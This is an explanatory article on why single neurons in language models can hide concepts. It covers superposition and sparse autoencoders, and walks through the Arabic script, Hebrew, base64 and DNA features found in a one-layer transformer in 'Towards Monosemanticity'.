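# Why single neurons can hide a language model's concepts: polysemantic neurons, superposition and the Arabic script feature

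## Neurons, directions and features

A language model is a neural network that takes in a text and gives a score to every possible next piece of it. Engineers choose the training procedure, but nobody writes down the rules that the trained network follows. Mechanistic interpretability is the branch of research that tries to recover those rules from the network's internal computations. Researchers therefore need parts of the network small enough to study one at a time. Neurons are the obvious candidate, and they work well for some concepts in some networks. But language models can often represent a concept cleanly, and use it in their predictions, without any single neuron standing for that concept.

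The standard example comes from *Towards Monosemanticity* (2023), in which Bricken, Templeton and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic analyzed a very small language model. They found a pattern across many neurons that responds to text in Arabic script, and called it "effectively invisible" to an analysis of the neurons alone. Understanding that claim requires knowing what a neuron is and what else a concept inside a model could be.

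### From letters to tokens

A model receives text as tokens, the entries of a fixed vocabulary. In English, a token is usually a word or a piece of one. Computers store text as bytes, and UTF-8, the usual encoding, uses one byte for an unaccented Latin letter and two for an Arabic one. A vocabulary can hold only a limited number of whole characters, so outside the Latin script the tokenizer (the program that cuts text into tokens) often uses single bytes as tokens instead. The model that Bricken and colleagues studied receives the Arabic letter ث, number U+062B in the Unicode catalogue of characters, as two tokens, `\xd8` followed by `\xab`, where each token is written as its byte value in base 16.

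The first byte of the letter narrows down the script considerably. In UTF-8, `\xd8` begins the encodings of U+0600 to U+063F and `\xd9` begins those of the next sixty-four code points, and these two ranges contain all the basic Arabic letters. The second byte alone is little help in identifying the script, because `\xab` completes the Arabic letter ث when it follows `\xd8` but the Latin letter ë when it follows `\xc3`.

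### One token through a one-layer transformer

The model that processes this `\xab` is a transformer, the architecture behind nearly all current language models. It has one layer, while large models have dozens.

The model first looks up the token's embedding, a list of 128 numbers that it learned in training for this vocabulary entry. This list is the starting value of what researchers call the residual stream. The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes the stream as a shared channel: each component of the model reads from it, computes something and adds the result back in.

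Attention comes next and is the only step that moves information between token positions. For each position, it computes weights over that position and the earlier ones, then adds in a weighted mix of the information at those positions. Information about the preceding `\xd8`, and about any Arabic text before it, can therefore reach the position of `\xab`.

After attention comes the MLP layer (short for multi-layer perceptron), which treats every position separately. Write $h$ for the 128 numbers now at the position of `\xab`. The layer computes

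$$x = \mathrm{ReLU}(W_1 h + b_1), \qquad \text{output} = W_2\, x + b_2 .$$

The matrix $W_1$ and the offsets $b_1$ turn the 128 numbers into 512 weighted sums. ReLU, the rectified linear unit, keeps each positive sum and replaces each negative one with zero. The matrix $W_2$ then combines the 512 results into 128 numbers, which the layer adds to the residual stream.

A **neuron** is one of those 512 coordinates of $x$, and the whole list $x$ is the **activation vector** for that token. These values are read after the ReLU but before $W_2$, because $W_2$ combines them into 128 sums that no longer show each neuron's value. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) use the same reading point in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, and note that earlier comparisons between neurons and other units used the layer's output after $W_2$ instead.

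One more matrix turns the final residual stream into a score, or logit, for every entry in the vocabulary, and a standard formula converts the scores into probabilities for the next token. In a one-layer model, everything between the neurons and the logits is linear except for a rescaling step (layer normalisation), so a researcher can calculate how much any pattern of neuron activity raises or lowers each token's score. In a deeper model, later layers would complicate this calculation.

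Bricken and colleagues trained this network on 100 billion tokens from the Pile, a public collection of text. They called it "the simplest language model we profoundly don't understand". Researchers at Anthropic had earlier analysed a one-layer, attention-only transformer by rewriting its computation so that the description no longer included the internal states. This method doesn't work once an MLP layer is added, so the 512 numbers in $x$ have to be decomposed in some way.

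### Why neurons look like natural units

An activation vector is a point in a 512-dimensional space, and we can describe that point using any set of axes. It isn't obvious why the neuron axes deserve more attention than others.

Some parts of a model have no privileged basis, meaning that what each coordinate represents is arbitrary. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) gives the argument for word embeddings. If we multiply every embedding by some invertible matrix $M$, and multiply the weights that read the embeddings by $M^{-1}$, the two changes cancel. The new model behaves identically, yet each coordinate of its embeddings now means something different.

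The trick fails once a nonlinearity acts on each coordinate separately. ReLU turns the point (1, −1) into (1, 0). If we first rotate the plane a quarter turn, the point's coordinates become (1, 1). Neither is negative, so ReLU leaves them unchanged, and rotating back gives (1, −1). The result therefore depends on the axes along which ReLU operates, which in an MLP layer are the neuron axes. They form a **privileged basis**, a set of axes that the architecture treats specially. Larger models often replace ReLU with smoother or gated functions, but these also act on each coordinate separately.

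So there is a reason to look at neurons first. Elhage and colleagues use the word "neuron" only for privileged axes like these, since in any other basis it makes no sense to ask whether a coordinate is interpretable. They also argue that the nonlinearity may encourage concepts to line up with the axes. In the early layers of InceptionV1, an image classifier, many neurons do correspond to simple features, such as a curve in a given orientation. But the encouragement is weak. A privileged basis makes alignment possible, but they warn that features often fail to align with it.

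### Why a concept can lie along any direction

The reason is that each of the 128 outputs of the second matrix, $W_2$, is a weighted sum over all 512 neurons. $W_2$ can therefore use a pattern in which one neuron is active at 0.6 and another at 0.8 as easily as a single neuron active at 1. Training rewards better predictions, and predictions can be equally good either way.

Such a pattern can be plotted for two neurons, with the value of neuron 1 on the horizontal axis, the value of neuron 2 on the vertical axis, and each token as a point. If a concept is represented by neuron 1 alone, its tokens lie along the horizontal axis. If a concept A always drives the two neurons in the ratio three to four, its tokens lie on a slanted line from the origin through the point (3, 4), farther out the more strongly A is present. An arrow of length 1 along this line has the coordinates (0.6, 0.8). This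 arrow is A's direction, and its coordinates give the proportions in which A drives the two neurons. The strength of A in a token is found by multiplying each neuron's value by the matching coordinate and adding the results. For a token at (3, 4), this gives 0.6 × 3 + 0.8 × 4 = 5.

Someone who records only neuron 1 sees a 3. A second concept B, whose tokens do lie on the horizontal axis, produces the same 3 at the point (3, 0). Neuron 1 responds to both concepts, so it is polysemantic if the two are unrelated. Telling which concept is present requires the full position on the sheet, because neuron 1 has the same value for both. In the one-layer model the sheet has 512 dimensions, so each arrow has 512 coordinates, but the geometry is the same.

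A **feature** is a property of the input that the model represents, and the working assumption is that each feature corresponds to a direction in activation space. The best-known evidence comes from word embeddings. Elhage and colleagues recall that subtracting "man" from the vector for "king" and adding "woman" gives the vector for "queen", as one would expect if gender and royalty are directions. The assumption requires only that the activation vector be a linear function of how strongly each feature is present. The feature itself, such as whether a text is in Arabic script, can be a complicated, nonlinear function of the input.

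Barez and colleagues distinguish two versions of this linear representation hypothesis. The strong version holds that directions are the best way to describe every concept, and the weak version holds that this is true of only some concepts. They see considerable evidence for the weak version but list counterexamples to the strong one, such as features that spread over several interacting subspaces. The Arabic script example requires only the weak version.

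An early estimate suggests that few directions stay close to a single neuron. It comes from Neel Nanda, an interpretability researcher outside Anthropic, whose replication Bricken and colleagues published alongside their own results. In another one-layer model, he found that a single neuron accounted well for 4% of the directions, and between two and ten neurons for another 4%. The remaining 92% were dense, with weight on a great many neurons, which he found "pretty surprising". The neuron axes were still privileged by kurtosis, a statistical measure. These figures describe the directions that his extraction method produced, so they reflect any biases in that method.

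The general idea is decades older than transformers. The chapter *Distributed Representations* (Hinton, McClelland and Rumelhart, 1986) contrasts local schemes, which use one computing element for each entity, with distributed ones, which represent each entity as a pattern over many elements and use each element for many entities. Hinton and colleagues saw that this overlap could be useful. A network that learns that chimpanzees like onions will automatically generalize this to gorillas, because the two patterns share units. Overlap between unrelated items is harmful and is called interference. Arora and colleagues cite a 1986 chapter by Paul Smolensky for the point that high-level concepts need not line up with individual neurons. In a later article, Smolensky described a research programme built on neurons that each help to encode several symbols and have no conceptual meaning by themselves.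 Olah's 2023 note, also titled *Distributed Representations*, divides the old notion into composition, which builds one item from several reusable properties, and superposition, which fits in more features than there are dimensions by letting their directions overlap.

### Finding the directions: sparse autoencoders

The gender direction in word embeddings is easy to find, since the researcher already has the words "man" and "woman" and can subtract one vector from the other. For an unfamiliar model nobody has a list of concepts to start from. Bricken and colleagues therefore used dictionary learning, a family of methods that takes a large set of vectors and searches for a stock of directions from which each vector can be assembled. They wanted to write every activation vector as

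$$x \approx b + \sum_i f_i(x)\, d_i .$$

Here each $d_i$ is a direction of length 1 with one coordinate per neuron, $f_i(x)$ is a nonnegative number measuring how active feature $i$ is on this token, and $b$ is an offset that is the same for all tokens. To be useful, the decomposition should be overcomplete, with more directions than neurons, and sparse, with nearly all the $f_i(x)$ equal to zero on any one token.

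Their tool was a **sparse autoencoder** (SAE), a network with one wide hidden layer that learns to reproduce its own input. Its first half, the encoder, computes the feature activations,

$$f(x) = \mathrm{ReLU}\big(W_e (x - b_d) + b_e\big),$$

and its second half, the decoder, rebuilds the activation vector from them, $\hat{x} = W_d f(x) + b_d$. The columns of $W_d$ are the directions $d_i$, and $b_d$ plays the part of $b$. Training adjusts all these weights to make the following loss small on average:

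$$\lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert_2^2 + \lambda \lVert f(x) \rVert_1 .$$

The first term is the squared error of the reconstruction. The second, the L1 penalty, is the sum of the feature activations multiplied by a coefficient $\lambda$ that the researcher sets. Penalizing the number of active features would be more direct, but Barez and colleagues explain that this number doesn't change under small changes to the weights, so it provides no gradient for gradient descent to use. They also explain that the directions must keep length 1 because otherwise the autoencoder could lower the penalty by shrinking every activation and lengthening every direction to compensate, without making the activations any sparser.

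After training, each unit of the autoencoder's hidden layer is a **learned feature**, an estimate of a feature of the model. Bricken and colleagues trained autoencoders with 512 to 131,072 hidden units on 8 billion activation vectors. They did most of their analysis on a set of 4,096 learned features, eight for every neuron.

Sparsity makes it possible to recover 4,096 unknowns from 512 numbers, even though a problem with far more unknowns than equations generally has infinitely many solutions. The two-neuron sheet shows how. Suppose we add a third concept, C, whose tokens lie along the vertical axis. Three directions now share two neurons, so a token at (3, 4) is ambiguous. It could be A at strength 5, B at strength 3 together with C at strength 4, or a blend of these readings. The L1 penalty is 5 for the first reading, 7 for the second, and in between for every blend, so the sparse solution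 is A alone.

That answer is wrong whenever B and C occur together, but it is a good bet because concepts are rare. If each of the three is present on one token in a thousand, independently of the others, A turns up a thousand times as often as B and C together. Real concepts are not independent, so the ratio in real text won't be this simple, but the principle carries over to high dimensions, where mathematicians call it compressed sensing. If concepts were present on half of all tokens, the method would have no basis for preferring one reading to another.

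Finding the exactly sparsest solution is NP-hard, so it is computationally intractable in general. An SAE's encoder instead makes one pass of weighted sums followed by a ReLU. Bricken and colleagues chose this limited method partly because it can handle billions of examples. Their other reason was that a stronger algorithm might find features in the activations that the model itself cannot read, whereas an encoder built much like an MLP layer should recover roughly what another such layer could.

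Even this single pass can partly separate overlapping features, because the weights that detect a feature can differ from the direction that represents it. On the sheet, B's direction is (1, 0). If its encoder used those same weights, it would output 3 for the token at (3, 4), where only A is present. With the weights (1, −1), it still outputs 3 at (3, 0), but at (3, 4) the sum is −1 and ReLU sets it to zero. Bricken and colleagues found something similar in their trained encoders, where features with closely related directions had encoder weights that tilted away from one another. In Nanda's replication, the two sets of weights for a feature had a median cosine similarity of only 0.5, where 1 means the same direction.

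Because the L1 penalty grows with the size of activations, it pushes them down even when a feature is clearly present. Barez and colleagues call this effect shrinkage, and several later SAE designs exist mainly to avoid it.

Like an SAE, a **transcoder** uses a wide, sparse set of units, but it learns to predict an MLP layer's output from the layer's input. It provides a substitute for the layer's computation, whereas an SAE describes what the activations contain at one point in the model.

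Low loss does not prove that a dictionary is good. Bricken and colleagues looked for a single number to measure an autoencoder's success and found none that satisfied them, so they combined several measures with inspection of the features. A more basic worry is that an autoencoder learns from activations, which reflect the text that produced them, so a learned feature might capture a regularity of the text that plays no part in the model's predictions. A feature's effect on the model's next-token scores provides a check, because the autoencoder receives no information about those scores during training. If a feature that is active on Arabic text also raises the scores of Arabic tokens, that agreement did not come from the training objective.

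## The Arabic script feature and three others like it

Bricken and colleagues ran this check and several others on four features from the dictionary of 4,096 learned features, and published the results in October 2023. The four features respond to Arabic script, Hebrew script, DNA sequences and base64, a way of writing binary data with 64 ordinary characters.

The Arabic script feature is labeled A/1/3450, where A is the transformer, 1 is the dictionary, and 3450 is the feature's place in that dictionary. (A label like A/neurons/489 refers to one of the transformer's own neurons.) The feature is active on text in Arabic, Farsi and Urdu, and possibly in other languages that use the same letters, so it responds to the script rather than to a particular language.

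Bricken and colleagues tried to establish five claims about each feature. Its context should usually be present when the feature is active (specificity), and the feature should usually be active when the context is present (sensitivity). It should affect the model's predictions in a way that fits the context. A similar feature should appear when the same method is applied to a different model. Finally, the feature should not correspond to any single neuron.

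### Labelling millions of tokens by formula

Measuring specificity requires knowing, for each of millions of tokens, whether it belongs to Arabic text. Nobody can label that many by hand, so the researchers wrote a formula for each context, which they call a proxy. For a string of tokens $s$, the proxy is

$$\log \frac{P(s \mid \text{context})}{P(s)} .$$

The log-likelihood ratio is positive when the string is more probable in that context than in the dataset as a whole. A logarithm was chosen because features add to the logits, which are also on a logarithmic scale, so training should push a useful feature to track a quantity of this kind. $P(s)$ was calculated by multiplying the frequencies of the individual tokens.

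For DNA, they treated the context as a random string of the letters A, T, C and G, each with probability 1/4. The string AGT then has probability 1/64, or about 0.016. If AGT made up one in a million tokens of the dataset, its score would be $\ln(0.016/0.000001)$, or about 9.7. But CAT also has probability 1/64, so it would score highly even in a capitalised headline about a cat. The researchers therefore scored DNA only on groups of at least two tokens. The base64 proxy works the same way, with a probability of 1/64 for each of the 64 permitted characters and $10^{-10}$ for any other.

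Arabic letters aren't random strings, so for scripts they used Bayes' rule:

$$P(s \mid \text{Arabic}) = \frac{P(\text{Arabic} \mid s)\,P(s)}{P(\text{Arabic})} .$$

When we put this into the proxy, $P(s)$ cancels and leaves the logarithm of $P(\text{Arabic} \mid s)/P(\text{Arabic})$. The numerator is easy to estimate because Unicode has separate blocks for Arabic letters, such as U+0600 to U+06FF. The researchers set $P(\text{Arabic} \mid s)$ to 1 if every character of the string comes from those blocks, and to $10^{-10}$ otherwise. The denominator is 0.13%, the share of training tokens in Arabic script. A wholly Arabic string therefore scores about 6.6, and any other string scores about −16.4.

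A byte such as `\xab` is not a character of any script on its own, so the researchers scored it by sampling its occurrences and taking the fraction that came from Arabic text. They also gave each token the highest score of any string that ends at it, because earlier tokens can affect what the model computes there. The byte `\xab` alone gets a middling score, but when it ends the letter ث, it takes the full score of the two-byte string `\xd8\xab`, which is a complete Arabic letter.

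The Arabic proxy is known to count a space in an Arabic sentence as not Arabic, because spaces and many punctuation marks are used in several scripts and lie outside the Arabic blocks. If a feature is active on that space, the comparison counts the activation as a false alarm.

### How closely the feature follows the script

By this measure, 81% of the tokens on which A/1/3450 is active are in Arabic script, about 600 times the script's share of the dataset. The percentage is 25% when the feature is barely active and 98% when its activation is above 5.

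According to the proxy, three in four tokens at the weakest activations are not Arabic script. Some of these may be errors in the proxy, but others are probably real errors in the feature. Bricken and colleagues suggest that a learned direction slightly misaligned with the feature it should capture would behave inconsistently at low activations. Weak activations also matter less than strong ones in this model, because a feature's effect on the logits is roughly proportional to its activation. When the researchers weighted each activation by its size, most of the total came from Arabic text.

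"Towards Monosemanticity" tests specificity more thoroughly than sensitivity to rule out polysemanticity. A feature that misses some Arabic text gives an incomplete account of Arabic in the model, but one that is also active on unrelated text would have the same defect as the neurons it was meant to improve on.

A/1/3450 misses some Arabic text. In a random sample of examples, it was inactive on five instances of the prefix ال, "al-", the Arabic equivalent of "the". Another feature specific to Arabic script, A/1/3134, was active in exactly those places. When the tokenizer splits a letter into two bytes, A/1/3450 is typically active only on the last byte, and a third feature, A/1/3399, is active on the first. At least one more feature, A/1/1466, also helps represent the script.

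The division between first and last bytes makes sense because the model has to predict different tokens after each. After `\xd8`, the next token should be a byte that completes the letter. After a finished letter, it could be the first byte of another letter, a whole letter or a space. In a smaller dictionary of 512 features, the researchers found the same alternation for Tamil, where a prefix such as `\xe0\xae` roughly indicates the Unicode block and the next byte specifies the character. For Chinese, which has dedicated tokens for many common characters, a single feature covered both whole characters and final bytes, since a new character can follow either.

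Other researchers found similar gaps at about the same time. *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (2023) describes a learned feature that is active only on apostrophes, but not on all of them. Such gaps could come from the autoencoder as well as from the model, and *A is for Absorption* (2024) studies how autoencoders divide a concept among several units.

To measure specificity and sensitivity together, the researchers computed the correlation between the activation of A/1/3450 and a yes-or-no version of the proxy (whether the score is above zero) over 40 million tokens. It was 0.74. When two yes-or-no variables are both rare, their correlation is close to the square root of the product of specificity and sensitivity, so a correlation of 0.74 and a specificity of 0.81 would imply a sensitivity of about two thirds. This is only a rough estimate, because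 the conversion ignores how the real activations vary in strength. It is consistent with the feature covering most Arabic text and its companion features covering the rest.

### What the feature does to the predictions

Everything so far concerns when the feature is active. To see what it does, the researchers first calculated its **logit weights**, the amounts by which it raises or lowers the score of each possible next token:

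$$w_i = U\,L\,\pi\,W_2\,d_i .$$

Read from right to left, this expression takes the feature's direction $d_i$ through the steps that follow the neurons. The matrix $W_2$ is applied first. Two more matrices then approximate layer normalisation: $\pi$ removes the mean and $L$ rescales each coordinate. Finally, the matrix $U$ produces the logits. Adding the same amount to every logit leaves the probabilities unchanged, so only differences between the weights matter. The researchers shifted the weights to make their median zero.

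For A/1/3450, most tokens have weights around zero, but a small, separate group has much higher weights. This group appears to consist of Arabic characters and tokens that help write them, especially `\xd8` and `\xd9`. Since the feature is active on the last byte of a letter, we should expect it to boost the first byte of the next letter.

The weights alone could overstate the feature's importance. They might be too small to matter once multiplied by realistic activations. Other features might always make Arabic tokens so improbable, wherever this one is active, that its boost has no effect. Or the approximation of layer normalisation might be poor. **Ablation** avoids these worries because it runs the actual model with the feature removed. The researchers ran a passage through the model up to the MLP layer, computed the feature's activation on every token, and replaced each activation vector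 $x$ with

$$x - f_i(x)\,d_i .$$

They then let the model finish its computation and recorded how the probability of each token in the passage changed. This procedure removes only the one feature. Whatever the autoencoder failed to reconstruct stays in $x$, so reconstruction errors can't have caused the change.

In one short passage, A/1/3450 was active on every token. Ablating it made the model worse at predicting all the tokens in Arabic script and better at predicting a full stop. The other passages shown follow the same pattern, and the only tokens the feature made less likely were punctuation marks that Arabic shares with other scripts. Some tokens had to become less likely, because probabilities sum to one and the feature raised those of Arabic letters. The effects were larger where the feature was more active, and were still present at about half the activation of the strongest examples.

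In a third experiment, Bricken and colleagues gave the model the text "1,2,3,4,5,6,7,8,9,10", which has an obvious continuation even for a model this weak, and held A/1/3450 at the highest value they had observed for it. They report that the model then produced Arabic text. Ordinary text would hardly ever activate the feature this strongly on a row of Latin digits, so the experiment shows what the direction can do. The ablations are better evidence that the model uses it when reading real Arabic.

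### A similar feature in a second model

The researchers had trained a second transformer, B, with the same architecture and on the same text but with different random starting weights. A neuron in one model has no particular relation to the neuron with the same number in the other. The researchers trained a dictionary on B in the same way and looked for the feature whose activations over about 41 million tokens correlated best with those of A/1/3450.

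The best match was B/1/1334, with a correlation of 0.91. It also responds to Arabic script, and at activations between 0 and 1 it is more specific than the original.

The logit weights of the two features agree much less, with a correlation of only 0.23. On a plot of the tokens, the Arabic ones stand apart, with high weights in both models. All the other tokens form a large cloud around zero, where a token's weight in one model is a poor predictor of its weight in the other. Bricken and colleagues attribute the cloud to interference. In their account, those weights would ideally be exactly zero, but the feature's direction overlaps with those of other features, so it inevitably slightly changes the probabilities of tokens unrelated to Arabic. Small changes to tokens that are already very improbable barely affect the model's predictions. Because the cloud contains nearly the whole vocabulary,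 it largely determines the correlation, even though the Arabic tokens are the ones that matter.

The match makes it unlikely that A/1/3450 is an accident of one training run. The match could still have a common cause, since both models learned from the same data and the same method produced both dictionaries. The researchers call such a match the most minimal version of universality one could hope for.

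### Looking for the feature among the neurons

A/1/3450 could still be a single neuron. A neuron is also a direction, with a coordinate of 1 on its own axis and 0 on all the others, and an autoencoder could return that direction as a feature. The researchers expected that some of their learned features might be neurons, and they looked for a neuron matching this one in three ways.

They first searched for Arabic script in the 20 dataset examples that most activated each neuron. Only one neuron had any, in a single example. Of its other 19 examples, 18 were in English and one was in Cyrillic.

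With 512 neurons, this search covers 10,240 examples. If these were tokens drawn at random from the training text, about 13 would be in Arabic script. Arabic is therefore rarer among the neurons' strongest examples than in the dataset, so someone labelling neurons by their top examples, which was common practice, would have had almost no reason to label any of them "Arabic". But top examples show only a neuron's strongest activations, so this search would miss a neuron that was moderately active on all Arabic text and very active on something else.

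The researchers next examined the feature's direction, which has length 1, so the squares of its 512 coefficients add up to 1. A feature that matched a single neuron would have one coefficient close to 1 and the rest close to 0, while a feature spread evenly across all 512 neurons would have coefficients of about 0.04 in size. A/1/3450 has 27 coefficients of at least 0.1 in size, which puts it between these extremes but far from a single neuron.

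The three coefficients largest in magnitude are all negative. In the decomposition of the activation vector, a negative coefficient means that the feature, when active, lowers the neuron's value relative to what the offset and the other features would give. Arabic text therefore lowers the values of the neurons with the largest shares in this direction, and a search for neurons that become more active on Arabic text would miss them.

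A direction with many coefficients could still represent little more than a single neuron. Suppose that a neuron responds strongly to Arabic and weakly to a few other things. The autoencoder could give this neuron a positive coefficient and use the remaining coefficients to cancel its unwanted responses, so the feature would be only a slightly cleaner version of the neuron. To test for this, the researchers looked for the neuron whose activations correlated best with the feature's over about 40 million examples. They had also tried picking the neuron with the largest coefficient, but found this less reliable. In a few earlier cases it had missed a seemingly similar neuron that the correlation did find, perhaps because neurons differ in the typical size of their activations.

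The neuron that best matched A/1/3450 was A/neurons/489. It responds to a mixture of non-English languages, and Arabic script makes up only a small part of the text that activates it. Many of the tokens it promotes most are Russian and Korean. Its logit weights for Arabic tokens are very slightly positive overall, and some are negative. The feature's logit weights cleanly separate Arabic tokens from the rest of the vocabulary, but the neuron's do not. The researchers describe the similarity between the two as "non-zero, but quite minimal".

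On this evidence the researchers called the feature effectively invisible. They had found no neuron from which anyone would have guessed that the model represents Arabic script. Arabic text must still affect the neurons, since the autoencoder found the feature using only their values. Neuron 489 even carries a little of the information, because knowing that a text probably isn't in English makes Arabic more likely.

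### Hebrew, base64 and DNA

The other three features went through the same tests. The table gives the main results for all four.

| Feature | Correlation with proxy | Correlation with best match in second model | Closest neuron by activation | What that neuron responds to |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arabic script (A/1/3450) | 0.74 | 0.91 | 489 | A mixture of non-English languages |
| Hebrew script (A/1/416) | 0.55 | 0.92 | 489 (correlation 0.1) | The same mixture |
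| Base64 (A/1/2357) | 0.38 | 0.85 | 470 (correlation 0.18) | Base64, code, HTML labels, parts of URLs |
| DNA (A/1/2937) | 0.8 | 0.92 | 67 | Mostly text other than DNA |

The Hebrew feature gives the clearest negative result. The researchers searched the top examples of every neuron for characters from the main Hebrew block of Unicode and found none. The best-matching neuron is again 489, so the dictionary's separate Arabic and Hebrew features have the same closest neuron. The correlation between neuron 489 and the Hebrew feature is only 0.1, so a linear prediction from the neuron's value would account for about 1% of the variance in the feature's activation.

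Otherwise, the Hebrew feature behaves much like the Arabic one. It is highly specific when strongly active, but at weak activations it also responds to some other text, especially in other languages with their own scripts. Some of the strong activations that the proxy counts as errors fall on spaces and punctuation, so the proxy's flaw affects this result too. The feature raises the scores of Hebrew characters and of incomplete pieces of them. A second feature, A/1/1016, is active on `\xd7`, the first byte of most Hebrew letters, and predicts the bytes that complete them. This split between two features may explain part of the lower correlation with the proxy.

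Base64 is the least clear-cut of the four cases. Its closest neuron, 470, responds noticeably to base64 strings, so a researcher reading through its examples would come across the concept. But the neuron also responds to code, HTML labels and parts of web addresses, and it most raises the probability of tokens such as filename endings. Bricken and colleagues conclude that it helps to represent base64 while largely doing other things. In earlier work, they had found a base64 neuron in models with a different activation function, designed to make neurons more monosemantic. So a concept without its own neuron in this model may have one in another.

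The base64 feature, A/1/2357, has by far the lowest correlation with its proxy, which the researchers attribute mostly to the proxy. The formula counts hexadecimal strings, which use only digits and the letters A to F, as base64 because they look so unlike ordinary text. The model has a separate feature for these strings, A/1/3817. Two other features also respond to base64 text, and one of them covers the single digits on which A/1/2357 is inactive.

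The logit weights for base64 also separate less sharply than those for Arabic. Almost no token is common both in Arabic script and outside it, whereas any group of Latin letters might occur in a base64 string. For example, `fr` could be part of a base64 string or an abbreviation for French. If a model raised the score of `fr` as much as that of an unmistakable base64 token, it would probably overestimate how likely `fr` is, since `fr` has a reasonable chance of appearing even without the increase.

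The DNA feature, by contrast, identifies DNA better than its proxy does. When the researchers examined examples where the two disagreed, the feature had correctly identified DNA in all but two. For instance, the proxy misses "TGG AGT" because of the space. The feature is also active on the apostrophe and hyphen in "5'-TCT", a standard way of marking the start of a DNA strand. These characters aren't DNA, but DNA should follow them, and ablating the feature there made the model worse at predicting the next letters. The feature most strongly promotes tokens such as AGT and GCC.

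This dictionary has only one DNA feature, A/1/2937. It may be inactive on the first few tokens of a sequence, when the model has little evidence of what the text is, but by the end of a long sequence it is the only active feature. Even so, no neuron resembles it. DNA makes up a tiny fraction of what activates neuron 67, the best match by activation. Neuron 227, which has the largest coefficient in the feature's direction, has no DNA sequences among its top examples.

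The proxy method works only when a short formula can recognise the context. Bricken and colleagues say they "cherry-picked" these four features "to be easier to analyze", and all four contexts have a small or distinctive set of characters that makes such a formula possible. Nobody could write one for text about fantasy games, another of their examples, and most features in the dictionary are more like the fantasy games feature. For each context, they studied mainly the feature most active in it. The four cases therefore show that a language model can have features with no matching neuron, but not how common such features are.

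Anthropic's *Decomposing Language Models Into Understandable Components*, a short summary for general readers, makes a broader claim. It lists features for DNA, legal language, HTTP requests, Hebrew text and other things, and describes most of these properties as "invisible when looking at the activations of individual neurons in isolation". The case studies support this for three of their four features and, with some reservations, for the fourth, base64. For the rest of the dictionary, the team compared how interpretable features and neurons were, using a human rater who didn't know which was which and a language model that wrote and tested explanations. Features scored much better in both comparisons. A low score means that a neuron's activity is hard to explain, but it doesn't establish that no neuron shows a particular concept. The researchers ran the search that could establish this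 on only a handful of features.

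## What it means for a feature to be invisible in the neurons

Bricken and colleagues describe the Arabic script feature as invisible to someone who studies the model one neuron at a time. The neurons together must contain the information about Arabic, because the autoencoder calculates the feature's activation from the 512 neuron values and nothing else. But the calculation needs a weight for every neuron, and no single neuron's value gives an analyst a reason to look for those weights.

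A concept is invisible in the neurons when some function of the whole activation vector recovers it, but examining the neurons one at a time would not lead anyone to suspect it. Whether a concept is invisible depends on how researchers examine the neurons, and they use several methods. They read the examples that activate a neuron most, or examples from its whole activation range. They look for the neuron whose activity correlates best with a concept. They ablate a neuron and see what the model loses. They also train a classifier, called a probe, on many neurons at once. Only the probe can be expected to detect a concept spread over many neurons. The other methods can miss it, for different reasons and to different degrees.

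### Reading a neuron's examples

Researchers usually label a neuron by collecting the 20 or so texts that activate it most. Texts containing a concept that activates the neuron weakly are pushed off this list by texts containing one that activates it more strongly. On the two-neuron sheet, concept A at strength 5 gives neuron 1 a value of 3, while concept B at the same strength gives it a value of 5. If A and B are about equally strong and equally common, texts with B fill the list and texts with A never appear, even though A activates neuron 1 every time. The search of the neurons' top examples for Arabic script found only one, as one would expect for a concept in A's position.

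Reading examples from a neuron's whole activation range includes moderate activations as well as strong ones. When Bricken and colleagues had a human rater score neurons and learned features, they divided the range between zero and each unit's maximum activation into 11 equal intervals and sampled from all of them. The chance that a particular concept appears in such a sample depends largely on how common it is among the tokens that activate the neuron.

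### How rarity hides a concept

The effect of rarity is easy to calculate for an invented neuron that is either on or off. Suppose Arabic script makes up a share $p$ of all tokens, and the neuron is on for a share $q$, including every Arabic token. Arabic then makes up $p/q$ of the neuron's active tokens. The chance that $n$ random active examples contain no Arabic is $(1 - p/q)^n$, and the correlation between the neuron and the script is

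$$r = \sqrt{\frac{p\,(1-q)}{q\,(1-p)}} .$$

Arabic makes up 0.13% of the training text. If a neuron activates on every Arabic token, and on 5% of all tokens, then Arabic makes up 2.6% of the tokens that activate it. The correlation between the neuron's activity and Arabic is only about 0.16. An analyst who looks at 20 random examples that activate the neuron has about a 59% chance of seeing no Arabic. The chance of seeing two or more Arabic examples is about 9%, so an analyst who sees any will probably see just one and dismiss it as noise.

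The result changes quickly with the neuron's selectivity:

| Tokens on which the neuron is on | Arabic share of these tokens | Chance of no Arabic in 20 examples | Correlation with Arabic |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.65% | 0.88 | 0.07 |
| 5% | 2.6% | 0.59 | 0.16 |
| 1% | 13% | 0.06 | 0.36 |
| 0.5% | 26% | 0.002 | 0.51 |
| 0.2% | 65% | almost 0 | 0.81 |

At around 1%, a sample of 20 examples includes two or more in Arabic about three-quarters of the time, and an analyst would start to wonder whether Arabic matters to the neuron. A larger sample only partly helps. At 5%, an analyst needs 114 examples for a 95% chance of seeing any Arabic, and Arabic is still a small fraction of the sample.

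Increasing the share of Arabic text helps much more. If Arabic made up 10% of the dataset and the neuron responded to all other text as before, about 70% of the tokens that activate it would be Arabic. The neuron would then look like an Arabic neuron, which would also be wrong, because it would still respond to other text.

Bricken and colleagues measured correlations of 0.1 and 0.18 between the Hebrew and base64 features and their closest neurons. Both are close to the value for the 5% neuron, but the comparison is loose because real neurons have graded activity and these correlations are with learned features rather than with the scripts themselves.

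Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues (2023) met the same problem in real models. In *Finding Neurons in a Haystack*, they warn that sufficiently rare features are likely to be "undetectable from random samples or summary statistics". One neuron seemed to detect the titles of scientific papers, with an F1 score (a combined measure of specificity and sensitivity) above 0.95. But titles accounted for less than half of its activations, and the rest were section headings. The score was high because the researchers had compared titles with random other tokens, which rarely come from section headings.

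A concept could be easier to find in a neuron with graded activity than in the on/off neuron, because the concept's tokens may bunch together in one part of the range. *Neurons Speak in Ranges* (Haider, Rizwan and colleagues, 2025) reports such bunching in several language models. In Llama-3.2-3B, for example, the values of the most relevant neurons formed a separate hump for each of four categories of news stories, with limited overlap. If Arabic occupied a band that contained only 0.5% of all tokens, sampling within that band would give the odds in the 0.5% row of the table, and about a quarter of the examples would be Arabic.

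It's unclear how far this finding extends to rare concepts, because news categories are broad and the researchers already had labels for them. Their "neurons" are coordinates of the hidden state that one layer passes to the next, rather than MLP neurons. In the early layers of GPT-2, the humps also overlapped substantially.

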